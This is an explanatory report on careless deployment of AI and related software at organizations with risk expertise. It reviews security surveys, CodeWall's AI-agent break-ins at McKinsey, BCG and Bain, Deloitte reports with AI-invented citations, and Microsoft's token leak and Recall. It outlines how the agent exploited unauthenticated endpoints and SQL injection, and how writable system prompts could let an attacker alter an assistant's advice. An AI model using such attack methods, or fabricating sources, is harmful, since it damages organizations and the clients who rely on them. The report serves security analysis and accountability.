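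The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), produced with the consulting firm Accenture, reports what looks like the opposite of IBM's result. In its survey, 64% of respondents said their organization had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all respondents, 40% said their organization repeated the review periodically and 24% said it did one only once. The survey ran between August and October 2025 and had 804 qualified respondents in 92 countries, including 316 chief information security officers and 105 chief executives.

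Both results can be true. IBM studied breached organizations, while the Forum surveyed senior people who agreed to answer questions about cybersecurity. The two studies also asked about different things. An organization can assess a tool without requiring anyone's approval to use it. The security team may then write a critical review of a tool that is already running, because it was asked for advice but has no decision rights.

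Having a process is also different from using it. The invented insurer could truthfully have answered yes to the Forum's question, even though its claims chatbot was never reviewed. A security chief is the natural person to ask about the process but is poorly placed to know which tools have bypassed it. The Forum's own text blurs this difference when it describes organizations that *have* a process as organizations that *are assessing* their tools.

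A 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, suggests that written AI policies can be much more common than tested controls. The share of respondents reporting a formal, comprehensive AI policy rose from 28% to 38%. Only 12% said their organization had a documented way to shut down or override an AI system and tested it regularly, and 56% did not know how long it would take to halt one in a security incident. In IBM's sample, by contrast, the share with AI policies fell from 37% to 32%. The two surveys' respondents are too different to show which direction companies in general are moving.

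### Official figures for ordinary businesses

Government statistics avoid some of these problems. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office commission a yearly survey of a representative sample of organizations, whether or not they have had a breach. For DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses and asked about AI security for the first time. About 31% were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices to manage AI risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

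The 24% may slightly understate how common AI security practices are among businesses that already use AI, because it includes companies that are only considering AI and have nothing to secure yet. Businesses with these practices make up 24% of 31%, or about 7.4% of all businesses, while 21% of all businesses had already adopted AI tools. Even if every business with these practices were an adopter, only about 35% of adopters would have them (7.4 ÷ 21).

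Ordinary security controls are much more common. DSIT found that 73% of all businesses, and 96% of large ones, restrict administrator rights to specific users. Among large businesses, 90% require two-factor authentication for at least some networks or applications. This contrast is closer to a measure of careless deployment than anything in IBM's study.

DSIT's Cyber Security Breaches Survey asked about AI practices in general, so a company that put its chatbot behind the usual login, without thinking of this as an AI measure, might have answered no. More than half of the businesses surveyed were micro businesses, and only 155 were large. The main report does not break down AI practices by size. The statistics regulator's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* called the figures clear and insightful but asked DSIT to state the margins of error plainly.

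One of the interviews that accompany the survey describes a medium-sized wholesale or retail business that moved to a new customer database without support for multifactor authentication. The interviewee had pointed this out when the work began, but the business adopted the database anyway. This fits the same pattern of organizations overruling expert advice, though the case was an ordinary software purchase with no mention of AI.

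### Banks and their supervisors

Banks have to employ risk specialists and let supervisors inspect their work, so they are a good place to look for the problem. In late 2025 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees. In its letter to the industry, APRA (2026) reported that most of them accepted that existing rules covered AI, but few had put governance into practice. Their identity and access management systems had not adjusted to AI agents. Staff used AI tools outside approved controls, and many firms relied on written policies or after-the-fact checks where a technical restriction could have prevented the problem. Many risk and internal audit departments lacked the skills to examine AI.

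APRA provides better evidence than the commercial surveys do that institutions with real risk departments have the problem, because it had access to the firms and has no security products to sell. But it gave no percentages and chose the firms itself, without comparing them with others that had weaker risk departments. It also criticized firms for treating AI as "just another technology", which led them to miss issues such as changes in a model's behavior after launch. That mistake differs from leaving AI out of normal governance, since a firm that treated its chatbot like any other technology would at least have given it a login.

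A British survey is relevant to diffuse ownership. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024) reports a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. It covered 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Three quarters of the firms used AI, and nearly half of those had only a partial understanding of the AI they used.

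*FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that 84% of firms had an accountable person for their AI framework, yet most also reported three or more accountable people or bodies. Over half had nine or more frameworks, controls or processes for governing AI. A firm can therefore name an accountable person and still split the responsibility. This may work well if each person knows their part, so the figures show that the conditions for diffuse ownership are common, but not that it caused any lapse. They are also two years old, and many firms have since started using AI agents.

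Some evidence suggests that AI teams do work within their organizations' governance. The European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops with 13 banks in nine countries and found that they were mostly building AI into their existing policies. Ten of the banks used AI for credit scoring and ten for fraud detection, areas where banks have long had specialist modeling teams. An ECB supervisor said in February 2026 that AI had since spread beyond those teams into everyday work, including internal knowledge tools. A bank may govern its credit model strictly but barely review the chatbot that searches its internal documents.

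### The comparison nobody has made

Testing whether risk expertise prevents careless deployment would require comparing organizations that have a lot of it with organizations that have little. The closest comparison comes from the World Economic Forum's survey, in which respondents rated their own organization's cyber resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from attacks. Of the organizations rated highly resilient, 83% assessed the security of AI tools before deployment, compared with 39% of those rated insufficiently resilient. The gap was wider for periodic reviews, at 71% against 20%.

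The highly resilient organizations were about twice as likely to check their AI, though about a tenth of them still said they had no process for it. This seems to undercut the puzzle, but the same person rated the organization's resilience and reported its AI process, and knowing about a good process is a reason to give a good rating. Also, 78% of the highly resilient organizations said they had the skills they needed for their security goals, compared with 15% of the others, so the survey may have compared organizations that can afford security staff with those that can't.

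The Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with weaker evidence. The Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 300 IT and security professionals in summer 2025. Organizations with comprehensive AI policies reported early adoption of AI agents more often (46%) than those with partial guidelines (25%) or those still developing a policy (12%). They were also more likely to have tried AI in their security work (70%, compared with 43% and 39% respectively).

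Google paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, although the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. Google sells AI and cloud services, so it benefits if customers believe that good governance goes with adopting AI early. The Alliance's report page, *The State of AI Security and Governance* (2025), calls governance the strongest predictor of readiness, but a survey taken at one time shows only that the two are correlated. A large, well-funded company might have both a thorough policy and many AI projects because it has the staff for them.

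Readiness is an odd measure of safety, because an organization that adopts AI agents early has more that can go wrong, whatever its policy says. No one checked the respondents' answers, either. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office would probably have given its own risk controls a good rating in January 2012, weeks before its losses began to mount. The respondents were also less confident than the headline suggests, with 73% either neutral or lacking confidence that their organization could carry out its AI security strategy.

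None of these surveys measured organizations' risk expertise independently and then checked the AI systems they were running, and no other published survey seems to have done so. Bank supervisors could probably come closest, because they already assess how well banks manage risk. They could ask each bank for a list of its AI systems and test how many lack a control that the bank requires elsewhere. The comparison would need banks of similar size and similar AI use, including some that had never had a breach.

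Without such a study, the disclosed cases can show that organizations with strong risk expertise sometimes deploy AI carelessly, but not that expertise makes little difference. The Forum's comparison, though weak, suggests that expertise helps. Even if it does, expert organizations could account for many of the known lapses because they run more AI. A firm that requires no login on 1% of its 1,000 AI systems has ten open systems, while a firm that requires none on 10% of its 20 systems has two.

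## McKinsey, BCG and Bain: missing access controls at firms that sell risk advice

McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and Bain are the best-known management consultancies, and all three advise companies on adopting AI. In spring 2026 a security startup called CodeWall reported that it had broken into an internal tool at each of them, with no help from inside. It used an AI agent that searches a company's public-facing systems for weaknesses and then attacks them as a criminal would. CodeWall told each firm what it had found and published an account after the firm had fixed the problem. Its own timelines give these dates, all in 2026:

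| Firm | Tool | Agent began | Firm told | Fixed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Lilli, an AI assistant | February 28 | March 1 | March 2 | March 9 |
| BCG | A data warehouse | March 12 | March 12 | March 14 | March 31 |
| Bain | Pyxis, a data platform with an AI chatbot | March 12 | March 17 | March 19 | April 13 |

Only Lilli was plainly an AI system. Pyxis was partly one, because its chatbot helps users query a large database. BCG's system was a data warehouse, and the only AI CodeWall described in it was an experiment that used a language model to classify about 26,000 companies. The BCG case therefore falls outside a strict definition of careless AI deployment, although its lapse was the most blatant of the three.

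### What was missing from Lilli

McKinsey launched Lilli, an AI tool that answers consultants' questions using the firm's own research, in July 2023. About a year later, 72% of the firm was using it. In an article for clients, McKinsey attributed Lilli's security to a "relentless focus on risk controls and security from day one" and offered clients a version of its architecture.

Programs communicate with a tool like Lilli through endpoints, web addresses that each accept one kind of request. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, anyone could read the technical documentation for more than 200 of Lilli's endpoints. Most required a login, but 22 did not, and one of those saved users' searches to Lilli's main database.

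That endpoint also had a SQL injection flaw, a type of vulnerability security engineers have known about for decades. SQL is a language for giving instructions to a database. If a program pastes a user's text straight into an instruction, an attacker can write text that the database will run as a command, and so read or change data the program was never meant to expose. The standard protection is to send the user's text separately, so that the database treats it only as data. Lilli's developers had done this for the values people entered but not for the field names sent with them. The database's error messages revealed a little more on each attempt, and after 15 attempts the agent was receiving live data. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the break-in took two hours and $20 worth of AI use.

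The same database held Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions that control how it answers and what it refuses to do. CodeWall could write to the database as well as read it, so an attacker with the same access could have changed the advice that tens of thousands of consultants received without touching Lilli's code. There is no public evidence that anyone did. CodeWall claimed that such a change would leave no trace in the logs. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), a skeptical outside commentary, calls this claim too absolute because some companies record changes to their databases.

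The missing logins are better evidence of carelessness than the database flaw. McKinsey required a login on most of Lilli's endpoints, so it knew about the control. Some endpoints, such as the login page, have to be open, but it is hard to see why one that writes to the main database would be. The database flaw is easier to excuse because it was in the field names and, according to the same commentary, most testing tools check only the values. CodeWall found that a widely used free scanner missed it.

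### What CodeWall reached and what McKinsey disputes

CodeWall listed 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million passages from McKinsey's research library. In its statement of March 11, McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. It added that its investigation with an outside forensics firm had "identified no evidence that client data or client confidential information were accessed". A person close to the firm said that McKinsey stored the files elsewhere and that they were "never at risk", according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*. If so, CodeWall saw only a list of file names. CodeWall says that the names alone were sensitive and that the list also included a download address for anyone who knew where to look.

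These accounts conflict less than they seem to. CodeWall mostly counted what an attacker could have reached, whereas McKinsey addressed only whether its investigators could show that someone had opened client information. In its statement, McKinsey did not deny that the endpoints lacked a login or that outsiders could have read the chat messages. The messages are the hardest part to reconcile because consultants used Lilli for client work, so if CodeWall opened more than a handful, some probably mentioned a client.

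The number of messages is plausible. About a year after the launch, McKinsey said Lilli was receiving 500,000 prompts a month. At that rate, it would have received about 16 million prompts in its first 32 months, or 32 million messages counting the answers, and use was growing. This supports CodeWall's estimate of how much the database held, but it doesn't show how much the agent read, and CodeWall published no screenshots or samples that would settle that. CodeWall also described the 57,000 accounts as every employee on the platform, but McKinsey has only about 40,000 staff, so some accounts may have belonged to people who had left.

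McKinsey's assurance also has limits. The firm announced the result of the forensic work on March 9, eight days after CodeWall's first email. The skeptical commentary considers this a short time to establish that nobody else had used the flaw, and a search for evidence of access can find only what the logs recorded. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's staff proofread and amended CodeWall's account before publication. If so, the account probably contains no error that McKinsey considered both serious and safe to correct in public.

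### BCG's open warehouse

BCG's lapse was simpler. CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* describes how the agent found a portal for BCG's data and AI tools, with public documentation for 372 endpoints. Most endpoints required a login, but one that didn't would run any database query sent to it and return the results, so the agent didn't need SQL injection. The endpoint's database account could also change the data.

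CodeWall counted 3.17 trillion rows, including 553 million records of jobs held by individuals, pay figures, and the names of 399 BCG data specialists matched to the consulting cases they worked on. BCG gave feedback on drafts of CodeWall's account but declined to comment in it. BCG said publicly that it had fixed the problem within hours and that the flaw affected only an isolated warehouse of anonymized, public data, according to Rankiteo's *Bain & Company and Boston Consulting Group* (2026), a cybersecurity rating company's summary of Financial Times reporting.

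BCG's phrase "anonymized, public data" is hard to reconcile with CodeWall's description. "Public" could be partly right, since the job histories may well come from public profiles even if BCG paid a supplier for them. But a list of named employees and their client cases is neither public nor anonymized. Either CodeWall misdescribed that part of the warehouse or BCG left it out of its description, and no independent investigator has published an answer.

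### Bain's published password

Part of Bain's private equity practice uses Pyxis to assess companies before an investment, as OODA Loop's *Bain & Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey* (2026) explains. Pyxis had a login, but according to CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*, the code its website sent to every visitor's browser contained a working username and password. The agent got in within 18 minutes, then found an endpoint that ran database queries through an account with access to 11 databases.

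CodeWall reported 159 billion rows of consumer purchases and 9,989 conversations with the chatbot, including questions from clients' staff about their competitors. It also found 36,869 login tokens, which prove to a system that a user has already signed in. The tokens stayed valid for a year and needed no second check, so an attacker could have used them to impersonate Bain employees.

AI Directory's *Hacker says it accessed Bain Pyxis AI tool using public code* reports that Bain brought in outside specialists, fixed the problem and added protections, but disagreed with CodeWall about what Pyxis was and how serious the exposure had been. According to Rankiteo's summary, Bain also says that Pyxis is separate from its core client systems and stores no proprietary data. The dispute depends partly on what counts as a client's data. An outside supplier provided the purchase records, and CodeWall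 describes them as sanitized, so Bain can fairly say that they weren't its clients' secrets. But the conversations contained clients' own questions. In one, a client's employee asked how many customers one company had lost to another, and a competitor would like to know that the client was asking.

Calling the published password careless in the strict sense requires knowing that Bain checks its other websites for exposed passwords, or requires a second check at login elsewhere. CodeWall provides some indirect evidence, reporting that most of Bain's public-facing systems were properly locked down, with Pyxis the exception.

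### How far CodeWall's interest affects the evidence

CodeWall sells automated attack testing, and each of its three accounts ends with an invitation to prospective customers. In March 2026 Price told the Financial Times that he was its only employee. By October the company had raised $4 million, and SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents* cites the three break-ins as demonstrations of the product. CodeWall therefore gains if readers think the exposures were enormous and that ordinary security tests can't find them, which is a good reason to be wary of its totals. The flaws themselves are harder to doubt, because each firm acknowledged a problem and fixed it.

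CodeWall also emphasized that it had succeeded at all three firms, but this doesn't show how often its agent would succeed at other companies. Price had asked an AI model to suggest well-known organizations that publish rules for outside security researchers, and CodeWall then tested BCG and Bain because it expected them to share McKinsey's problems. It has not published a list of companies where the agent found nothing.

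An attacker also needs to find only one mistake. Suppose a firm has 1,000 public-facing systems and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being left open, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is open is about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). A firm could be very good at security and still appear in one of CodeWall's reports. The three cases are therefore weak evidence that the consultancies were careless in general, though this doesn't excuse leaving those particular endpoints open.

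### Was Lilli just ordinary insecure software?

Several security specialists thought the McKinsey case had little to do with AI. D'Angelo's *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* describes familiar web-software mistakes that happened to give access to an AI system. D'Angelo is a co-founder of Promptfoo, which sells tools for testing AI. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports company Dream11, gave a similar account, and the security firm Salt blamed McKinsey's exposed interfaces, as SmarterX's *An AI Agent Broke Into McKinsey's Internal Platform in Under Two Hours* reports.

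They are right about how the agent got in. D'Angelo adds that AI changed what an intruder could do afterwards, because anyone with write access to an ordinary database could now control the advice Lilli gave. A single missing login requirement also does more damage when the tool behind it holds a firm's research and conversations in one place.

If the missing login was an ordinary security failure, the newness of AI doesn't excuse it, but the case is also weaker evidence about AI projects in particular. If McKinsey's payroll and travel systems have open endpoints just as often, the cause is how the firm secures software in general, and the AI team did nothing unusual. Only McKinsey could make that comparison, and it has not published one.

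### Who was responsible for Lilli's security?

Everything McKinsey has published about how it built Lilli predates the break-in and was meant to impress clients. A small team made the first prototype in one week in March 2023. In May a larger team built a working version in about five weeks, and 200 people then tested it, according to McKinsey's *Building Lilli at the speed of change*. Security was one of five criteria for technical decisions, along with cost, timing, performance and scalability, and one of the project's teams was responsible for "safety and security". *Five lessons from Lilli’s development* describes a central role in compliance and security for a separate data strategy team, which included legal and risk professionals.

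So McKinsey's risk experts were part of the Lilli project, at least on paper, whereas the invented insurer bypassed its experts when it built its chatbot. That doesn't show that McKinsey's experts reviewed the endpoints, since legal and risk staff may have spent their time on privacy and copyright.

Ownership is harder to establish. People Matters' *McKinsey launches Lilli* reports that the technology department under Jacky Wright, then McKinsey's chief technology officer, developed Lilli, and that the senior partner Erik Roth led the work. Counting the security and data strategy teams, at least four people or groups had some claim to responsibility. Ownership may have been diffuse, or the work may have been sensibly divided, with one named engineer who was supposed to check every endpoint and missed some. McKinsey has not said who that engineer would have been. After Lilli misinterpreted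 users' questions, the firm did conclude that the project needed clearer accountability and more frequent sign-offs, but this concerned the quality of answers.

Commentators have been more confident that speed was to blame. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) attributes the McKinsey case to a "rushed or misconfigured" deployment, and AI Directory says speed was the common factor at all three firms. Price has suggested the same. None of them cites a deadline, a skipped review or an overruled warning, and they inferred haste from a basic mistake in a fashionable technology.

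The first version of Lilli was built quickly, but Roth said in a podcast transcript published by McKinsey that the team then deliberately slowed down, launching to about 2,500 colleagues and adding others in waves. The slower rollout was meant to help the team learn from users, which wouldn't reveal an open endpoint, so it is only modest evidence against haste as the explanation. The two years that followed are stronger evidence. A rushed launch might explain why a login was missing in 2023, but not why it was still missing in 2026, by which time the team had grown from four people to more than 150. Developers may also have added the endpoint later, under pressures unknown outside the firm.

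Slightly more is known about what went wrong after the launch. Price told The Stack that McKinsey tested its systems rigorously, and that neither its own tools nor outside testers had found the flaw in more than two years. Price has a commercial reason to say that conventional testing fails, and McKinsey has not confirmed the account. If it is true, Lilli passed its security reviews, which would have reassured anyone who asked. The testers could have missed the injection flaw for the technical reason already given, but to find the endpoints that required no login, they only had to list the endpoints and send each one a request without a password. Most likely, either nobody asked them to do this, or somebody saw the result and assumed those endpoints were meant to be open.

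There is almost no evidence of how the lapses at BCG and Bain happened. CodeWall supposes that a developer at Bain put the Pyxis password in a settings file, that the file was accidentally included in the public website, and that no reviewer noticed. Passwords commonly leak this way, but CodeWall is guessing that this one did.

### Deloitte's unchecked reports

Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting firms, also sells risk advice. Its best-known AI lapse was a report to the Australian government that contained AI-generated errors, including references to academic works that do not exist. Deloitte Australia refunded part of its fee in 2025. The lapse involved no break-in or leak of confidential data. The missing control was a check of the sources before the report went to the client. Deloitte was almost certainly familiar with that control, since much of an auditor's work is checking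 claims against documents.

Similar complaints about Deloitte followed elsewhere. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes a healthcare report for a Canadian provincial government that cited several invented studies under the names of real researchers. Cross (2026), in *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing*, reports that Wellington's mayor said AI had written "large chunks" of a $435,000 report on the city council's staffing, and that the report counted some staff twice and overstated expenses by $21.5 million. Deloitte had warned in the small print that the report's assumptions needed validation and that nobody should rely on it for decisions. Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, reports that Western Australia asked for its money back in October 2026 over a report on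 universities with fake references and wrong sums.

These errors don't necessarily mean that Deloitte learned nothing from the first refund. Clients may not have discovered the errors in the order Deloitte made them, and Deloitte's national firms are separate businesses that may not share their lessons. The Wellington errors are also weaker evidence of careless AI use than the invented references, because people were double-counting staff long before AI.

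Outsiders could find Deloitte's lapses more easily than those of the other three consultancies, because anyone who reads a published report can search for a reference and discover that it doesn't exist. McKinsey's clients had no comparable way to notice that Lilli could be accessed without a login. Neither did the consultants who used it every day, because they had all signed in.

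## Microsoft: a leak by AI researchers and the launch of Recall

Microsoft sells security products and employs specialists who attack its own software before criminals can. In 2023 and 2024, outsiders found two serious weaknesses in its AI work. Its AI researchers had published a link that exposed internal files, and its Windows group had announced Recall, a feature that stored a searchable but weakly protected history of a user's screen. Between the two disclosures, a government board examined how the company managed security, and no comparable inquiry exists for McKinsey, BCG or Bain.

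### A link that opened 38 terabytes

Microsoft's AI research division posted a link on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for downloading image-recognition models from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In June 2023 researchers at the cloud security company Wiz discovered that the link gave access to the whole storage account. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the account also held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees.

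Anyone with the link could read, overwrite or delete files. The models were stored in a format that can run code when loaded, so an attacker could have hidden malicious code in a model that other researchers would download from Microsoft's page. Neither company reported any sign that this had happened.

When Microsoft and Wiz disclosed the leak on September 18, Microsoft (2023) described it in milder terms than Wiz did. It said the exposed data came from two former employees, included no customer data and put no other internal service at risk. The last claim is hard to reconcile with the passwords and keys that Wiz found, unless they no longer worked.

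The researchers first published the link on July 20, 2020, and set it to expire on October 5, 2021. On October 6, 2021, someone extended it for 30 years, to October 6, 2051. Microsoft disabled the link on June 24, 2023, two days after Wiz reported it and almost three years after it was first published. In its account of the leak, Microsoft recommended that such links last an hour or less.

### Why security staff could not easily see the link

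The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a string of characters that gives whoever holds it access to stored files. The person who creates the token chooses which files it covers, what the holder may do with them and when it expires.

According to Wiz, administrators could not easily keep track of these tokens. When an employee creates a token of the kind used here, the employee's browser fetches the storage account's secret key and signs the token itself, so Azure has no record that the token exists. Azure accepts any token with a valid signature, yet an administrator who inspects the account sees that it is private. Administrators can turn on logging for each account, at extra cost, but the logs show only tokens that someone has used. To cancel a single such token, they have to replace the account's key, which also disables every other token signed with it.

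### Was the AI team outside security governance?

Wiz advised companies to give security teams more visibility into AI research and to set clear rules for sharing AI datasets. The advice makes the leak sound like a clear case of an AI team working outside security governance.

Microsoft's account complicates that description. The company scans all its own and its affiliates' public code repositories, including old versions, for exposed passwords and tokens. The scanner had found this link on the AI researchers' page, but the finding was wrongly recorded as a false positive. Microsoft said it had fixed the root cause and that the scanner now reported such tokens properly, which suggests a software fault more than a careless reviewer. It did not say when the scanner had found the link, so the warning could have been missed weeks or years earlier.

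At least one central security control therefore covered the AI team, unlike the invented insurer's chatbot, which no reviewer ever saw. But the scanner could catch a mistake only after publication. A reviewer who looked at the link beforehand might have asked why public models shared a storage account with staff backups. Neither company mentions such a review, so it is unclear whether Microsoft required one of other teams.

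The problem was not confined to Microsoft's AI teams. Trend Micro, another security company, found an overly permissive token in the public installation listing for PC Manager, a Microsoft maintenance tool for Windows. Anyone with the token could read, write, delete and list files. The installer's file name contains the date September 18, 2023, the day Microsoft disclosed the AI researchers' leak. This token was less extreme than the researchers' token, since it covered one container of files and expired after about six months. One example can't show whether AI teams made this mistake more often than other teams.

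Wiz also linked the leak to engineers racing to bring AI into production. That explanation fits poorly, because the link came from researchers who published image-recognition models in 2020, and someone renewed it more than a year later. Wiz sells tools for finding exposed tokens, so it benefits if customers see this as a new danger that comes with AI. The leak also falls outside the strict definition of careless deployment, because it came from a download link, not an AI system in use.

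### What the Cyber Safety Review Board found

A week before Wiz reported the link, the US State Department noticed unusual activity in its email, which Microsoft hosted. The intrusion did not involve AI, but it led to an unusually thorough outside examination of Microsoft's security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US body of government and private-sector experts, interviewed 20 organizations and individual experts, and Microsoft cooperated fully.

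According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), hackers linked to the Chinese government obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. They used it to forge login tokens, which let them into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

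Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. Its sign-in system for business customers replaced such keys automatically, but staff replaced them by hand in the older consumer system. In 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing the consumer keys altogether after a major outage linked to the manual process. It had no alert for keys that were too old. A separate flaw let the consumer key give access to business accounts too. The case resembles careless AI deployment, although it didn't involve AI, because Microsoft had a control on one system and didn't apply it to a comparable one.

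The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". Its reasons included the following:

- Microsoft did not detect the theft itself. The State Department did, using a log that cost extra.
- Other large cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked.
- Microsoft published a probable explanation for the theft, soon realized it had no evidence for it, and took about six months to correct it.
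- Another state-backed group had broken into sensitive corporate email accounts, in an incident Microsoft disclosed in January 2024.

The comparison with other providers shows that some in the industry knew better. The Board did not examine AI teams, but its findings weaken any explanation of the researchers' leak that treats AI as a special case. If Microsoft had neglected security in its core sign-in system, its AI researchers could have made a serious mistake even under the company's normal governance.

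The Board released its findings on April 2, 2024, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures* reported. It recommended that Microsoft's leaders consider prioritizing security work over new features until security had substantially improved, and that the company assess and address security risks before releasing any feature. Bill Gates had given employees a similar instruction in 2002, and the Board thought Microsoft had since moved away from it.

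### "Do security," then Recall

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded with a memo to all employees, *Prioritizing security above all else*, which the trade publication Cloud Wars dates to May 3, 2024. He told anyone who had to choose between security and another priority to "Do security", even if that meant putting it ahead of new features. He also required products to have their protections on by default.

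Seventeen days later, Microsoft announced Recall for Copilot+ PCs, a new line of computers. Recall took a screenshot every few seconds, and AI running on the computer made the screenshots searchable, so a user could find a half-remembered web page by describing it. Microsoft planned to release a preview of Recall with the computers on June 18.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who had once worked at Microsoft, got Recall running on his own computer before the launch. In *Stealing everything you’ve ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*, he reported that Recall copied the text from every captured screen into an unprotected database in the user's folder. Windows encrypted the disk, but this mainly protects against theft of the computer. Once the owner logs in, Windows decrypts files for any program the owner runs, including malware. Beaumont tested this with a common type of password-stealing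 malware. Microsoft's own security software detected it but took more than ten minutes to deal with it, and by then the malware had taken his Recall data.

The critique was public by June 1, when the programmer Simon Willison linked to it in *Stealing everything you’ve ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC* (2024). On June 7 Microsoft announced that users would have to turn Recall on themselves and confirm their identity before searching it. It also said it had encrypted the search database, which supports Beaumont's description of the original one. On June 13 it withdrew Recall from the June 18 launch and said volunteer testers would get it first, according to Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024).

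Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024), published on September 27, describes a much stronger design:

| | Announced in May 2024, according to Beaumont | Redesigned by September 2024, according to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Default setting | On | Off |
| Text from the screen | Plain text in the user's folder | Encrypted, with keys protected by a security chip |
| Access | Any program running under the user's login | Recall only, after a separate identity check |
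| Card numbers and similar data | No automatic filter | Filter on by default |

The redesigned Recall decrypts data inside an enclave, an isolated part of the computer's memory that even an administrator cannot read. Microsoft released it to testers on November 22, 2024 (Microsoft, *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders*, 2024), and to all Copilot+ PC users in April 2025 (GeekWire, 2026).

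Recall was strictly a near miss, because Microsoft withdrew the weak version before its general release. It is also debatable whether Microsoft required stronger protection for comparable data, since malware running under a user's login can steal many other files too. But few of those files record nearly everything a person has read, and Recall clearly broke Nadella's rule about defaults.

### Why didn't the order reach the product?

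Beaumont asked Microsoft to review the decisions that had led to Recall. Microsoft described the new architecture in detail but did not explain how it had approved the first design, so any explanation has to rely on indirect evidence.

Timing partly explains this, since engineers had presumably settled most of the design before Nadella sent the memo. But Microsoft had had a company-wide security program, the Secure Future Initiative, since November 2023, and the Board had advised it in April to assess risks before releasing features. Microsoft also had 46 days between the memo and the planned launch. It announced a new default and an identity check only 18 days after unveiling Recall, so at least some of the fixes did not need a long redesign.

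Nadella also told employees what to do when they faced a tradeoff, which helps only if they notice one. Recall's developers may have thought it was already secure, because the images never left the computer and the disk was encrypted. In its June announcement, Microsoft was still emphasizing that Recall stored everything locally. Those measures protect against a stolen laptop or a company spying on its users, but not against malware on a computer whose owner has logged in. There is no public record of what the developers believed, but if they did think Recall was secure, they resembled the NASA managers who sincerely believed that *Challenger* was safe to launch.

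An independent reviewer might have noticed the gap. Analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2024) wrote that Microsoft had kept Recall a closely guarded secret and appeared to have developed it without any security review. They inferred this from the result. In September, Microsoft said that its internal attack team had spent months reviewing and testing Recall and that an outside company had tested it too, but gave no dates. If the internal team began before May, it either missed the problem or raised it and was overruled. If it began in June, the specialists most likely to catch the problem had not reviewed Recall before then.

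In either case, secrecy deprived Microsoft of an easy check. The company normally tests Windows features on volunteers, and Beaumont found the weakness after only about a week with the software. Microsoft kept Recall from its testers on purpose, presumably to surprise competitors and customers, so this was not structural secrecy.

Production pressure is also a plausible explanation. Recall was a selling point for computers from every major manufacturer, and Beaumont counted ten models already on order. But Microsoft withdrew Recall five days before the launch without postponing the computers, so the hardware schedule did not force it to ship the feature. Nobody has published evidence that a Microsoft employee asked for more time and was refused.

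Microsoft may have needed someone with the authority to stop a launch. Nadella made everyone responsible for security and promised to tie leaders' pay to it, but he did not name anyone who could stop one. His order still seems to have mattered later, because it is harder for a company to ignore its own rule when outsiders publicly hold it to that rule. Beaumont quoted the order to argue for a delay, and Microsoft cited its commitment to put security first when it withdrew Recall.

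### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft tied pay to security, but the effect on Nadella was small. At his request, the board cut his cash bonus for the 2024 fiscal year from $10.66 million to $5.2 million, as Fortune (2024) reported from the company's proxy statement. His total pay still rose from $48.5 million to more than $79 million, according to GeekWire, so the cut equaled about 7% of what he received. The press report *Satya Nadella’s wage reaches US$96 million as Microsoft shares rise* gives his cash bonus for the following year as $9.56 million and describes that year as the first in which security formally counted toward executive pay.

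Microsoft also added security to every employee's performance review, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Asks All of Its Employees to Prioritize Security*. This could matter more than the chief executive's bonus, because employees below Nadella choose default settings and decide when to ask for a review. Its effect depends on whether a manager would give a good rating to someone who delayed a popular feature.

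By April 2025 Microsoft had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on the Secure Future Initiative (SFI) for 11 months, according to its *Securing our future* (2025). Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* criticized the company's first progress report, pointing out that Microsoft had halted development of its main software after Gates's 2002 order but did not do so this time, while it was rushing to add AI to everything. A company that halts development shows that it will delay its products for security, but it can also improve security without doing so.

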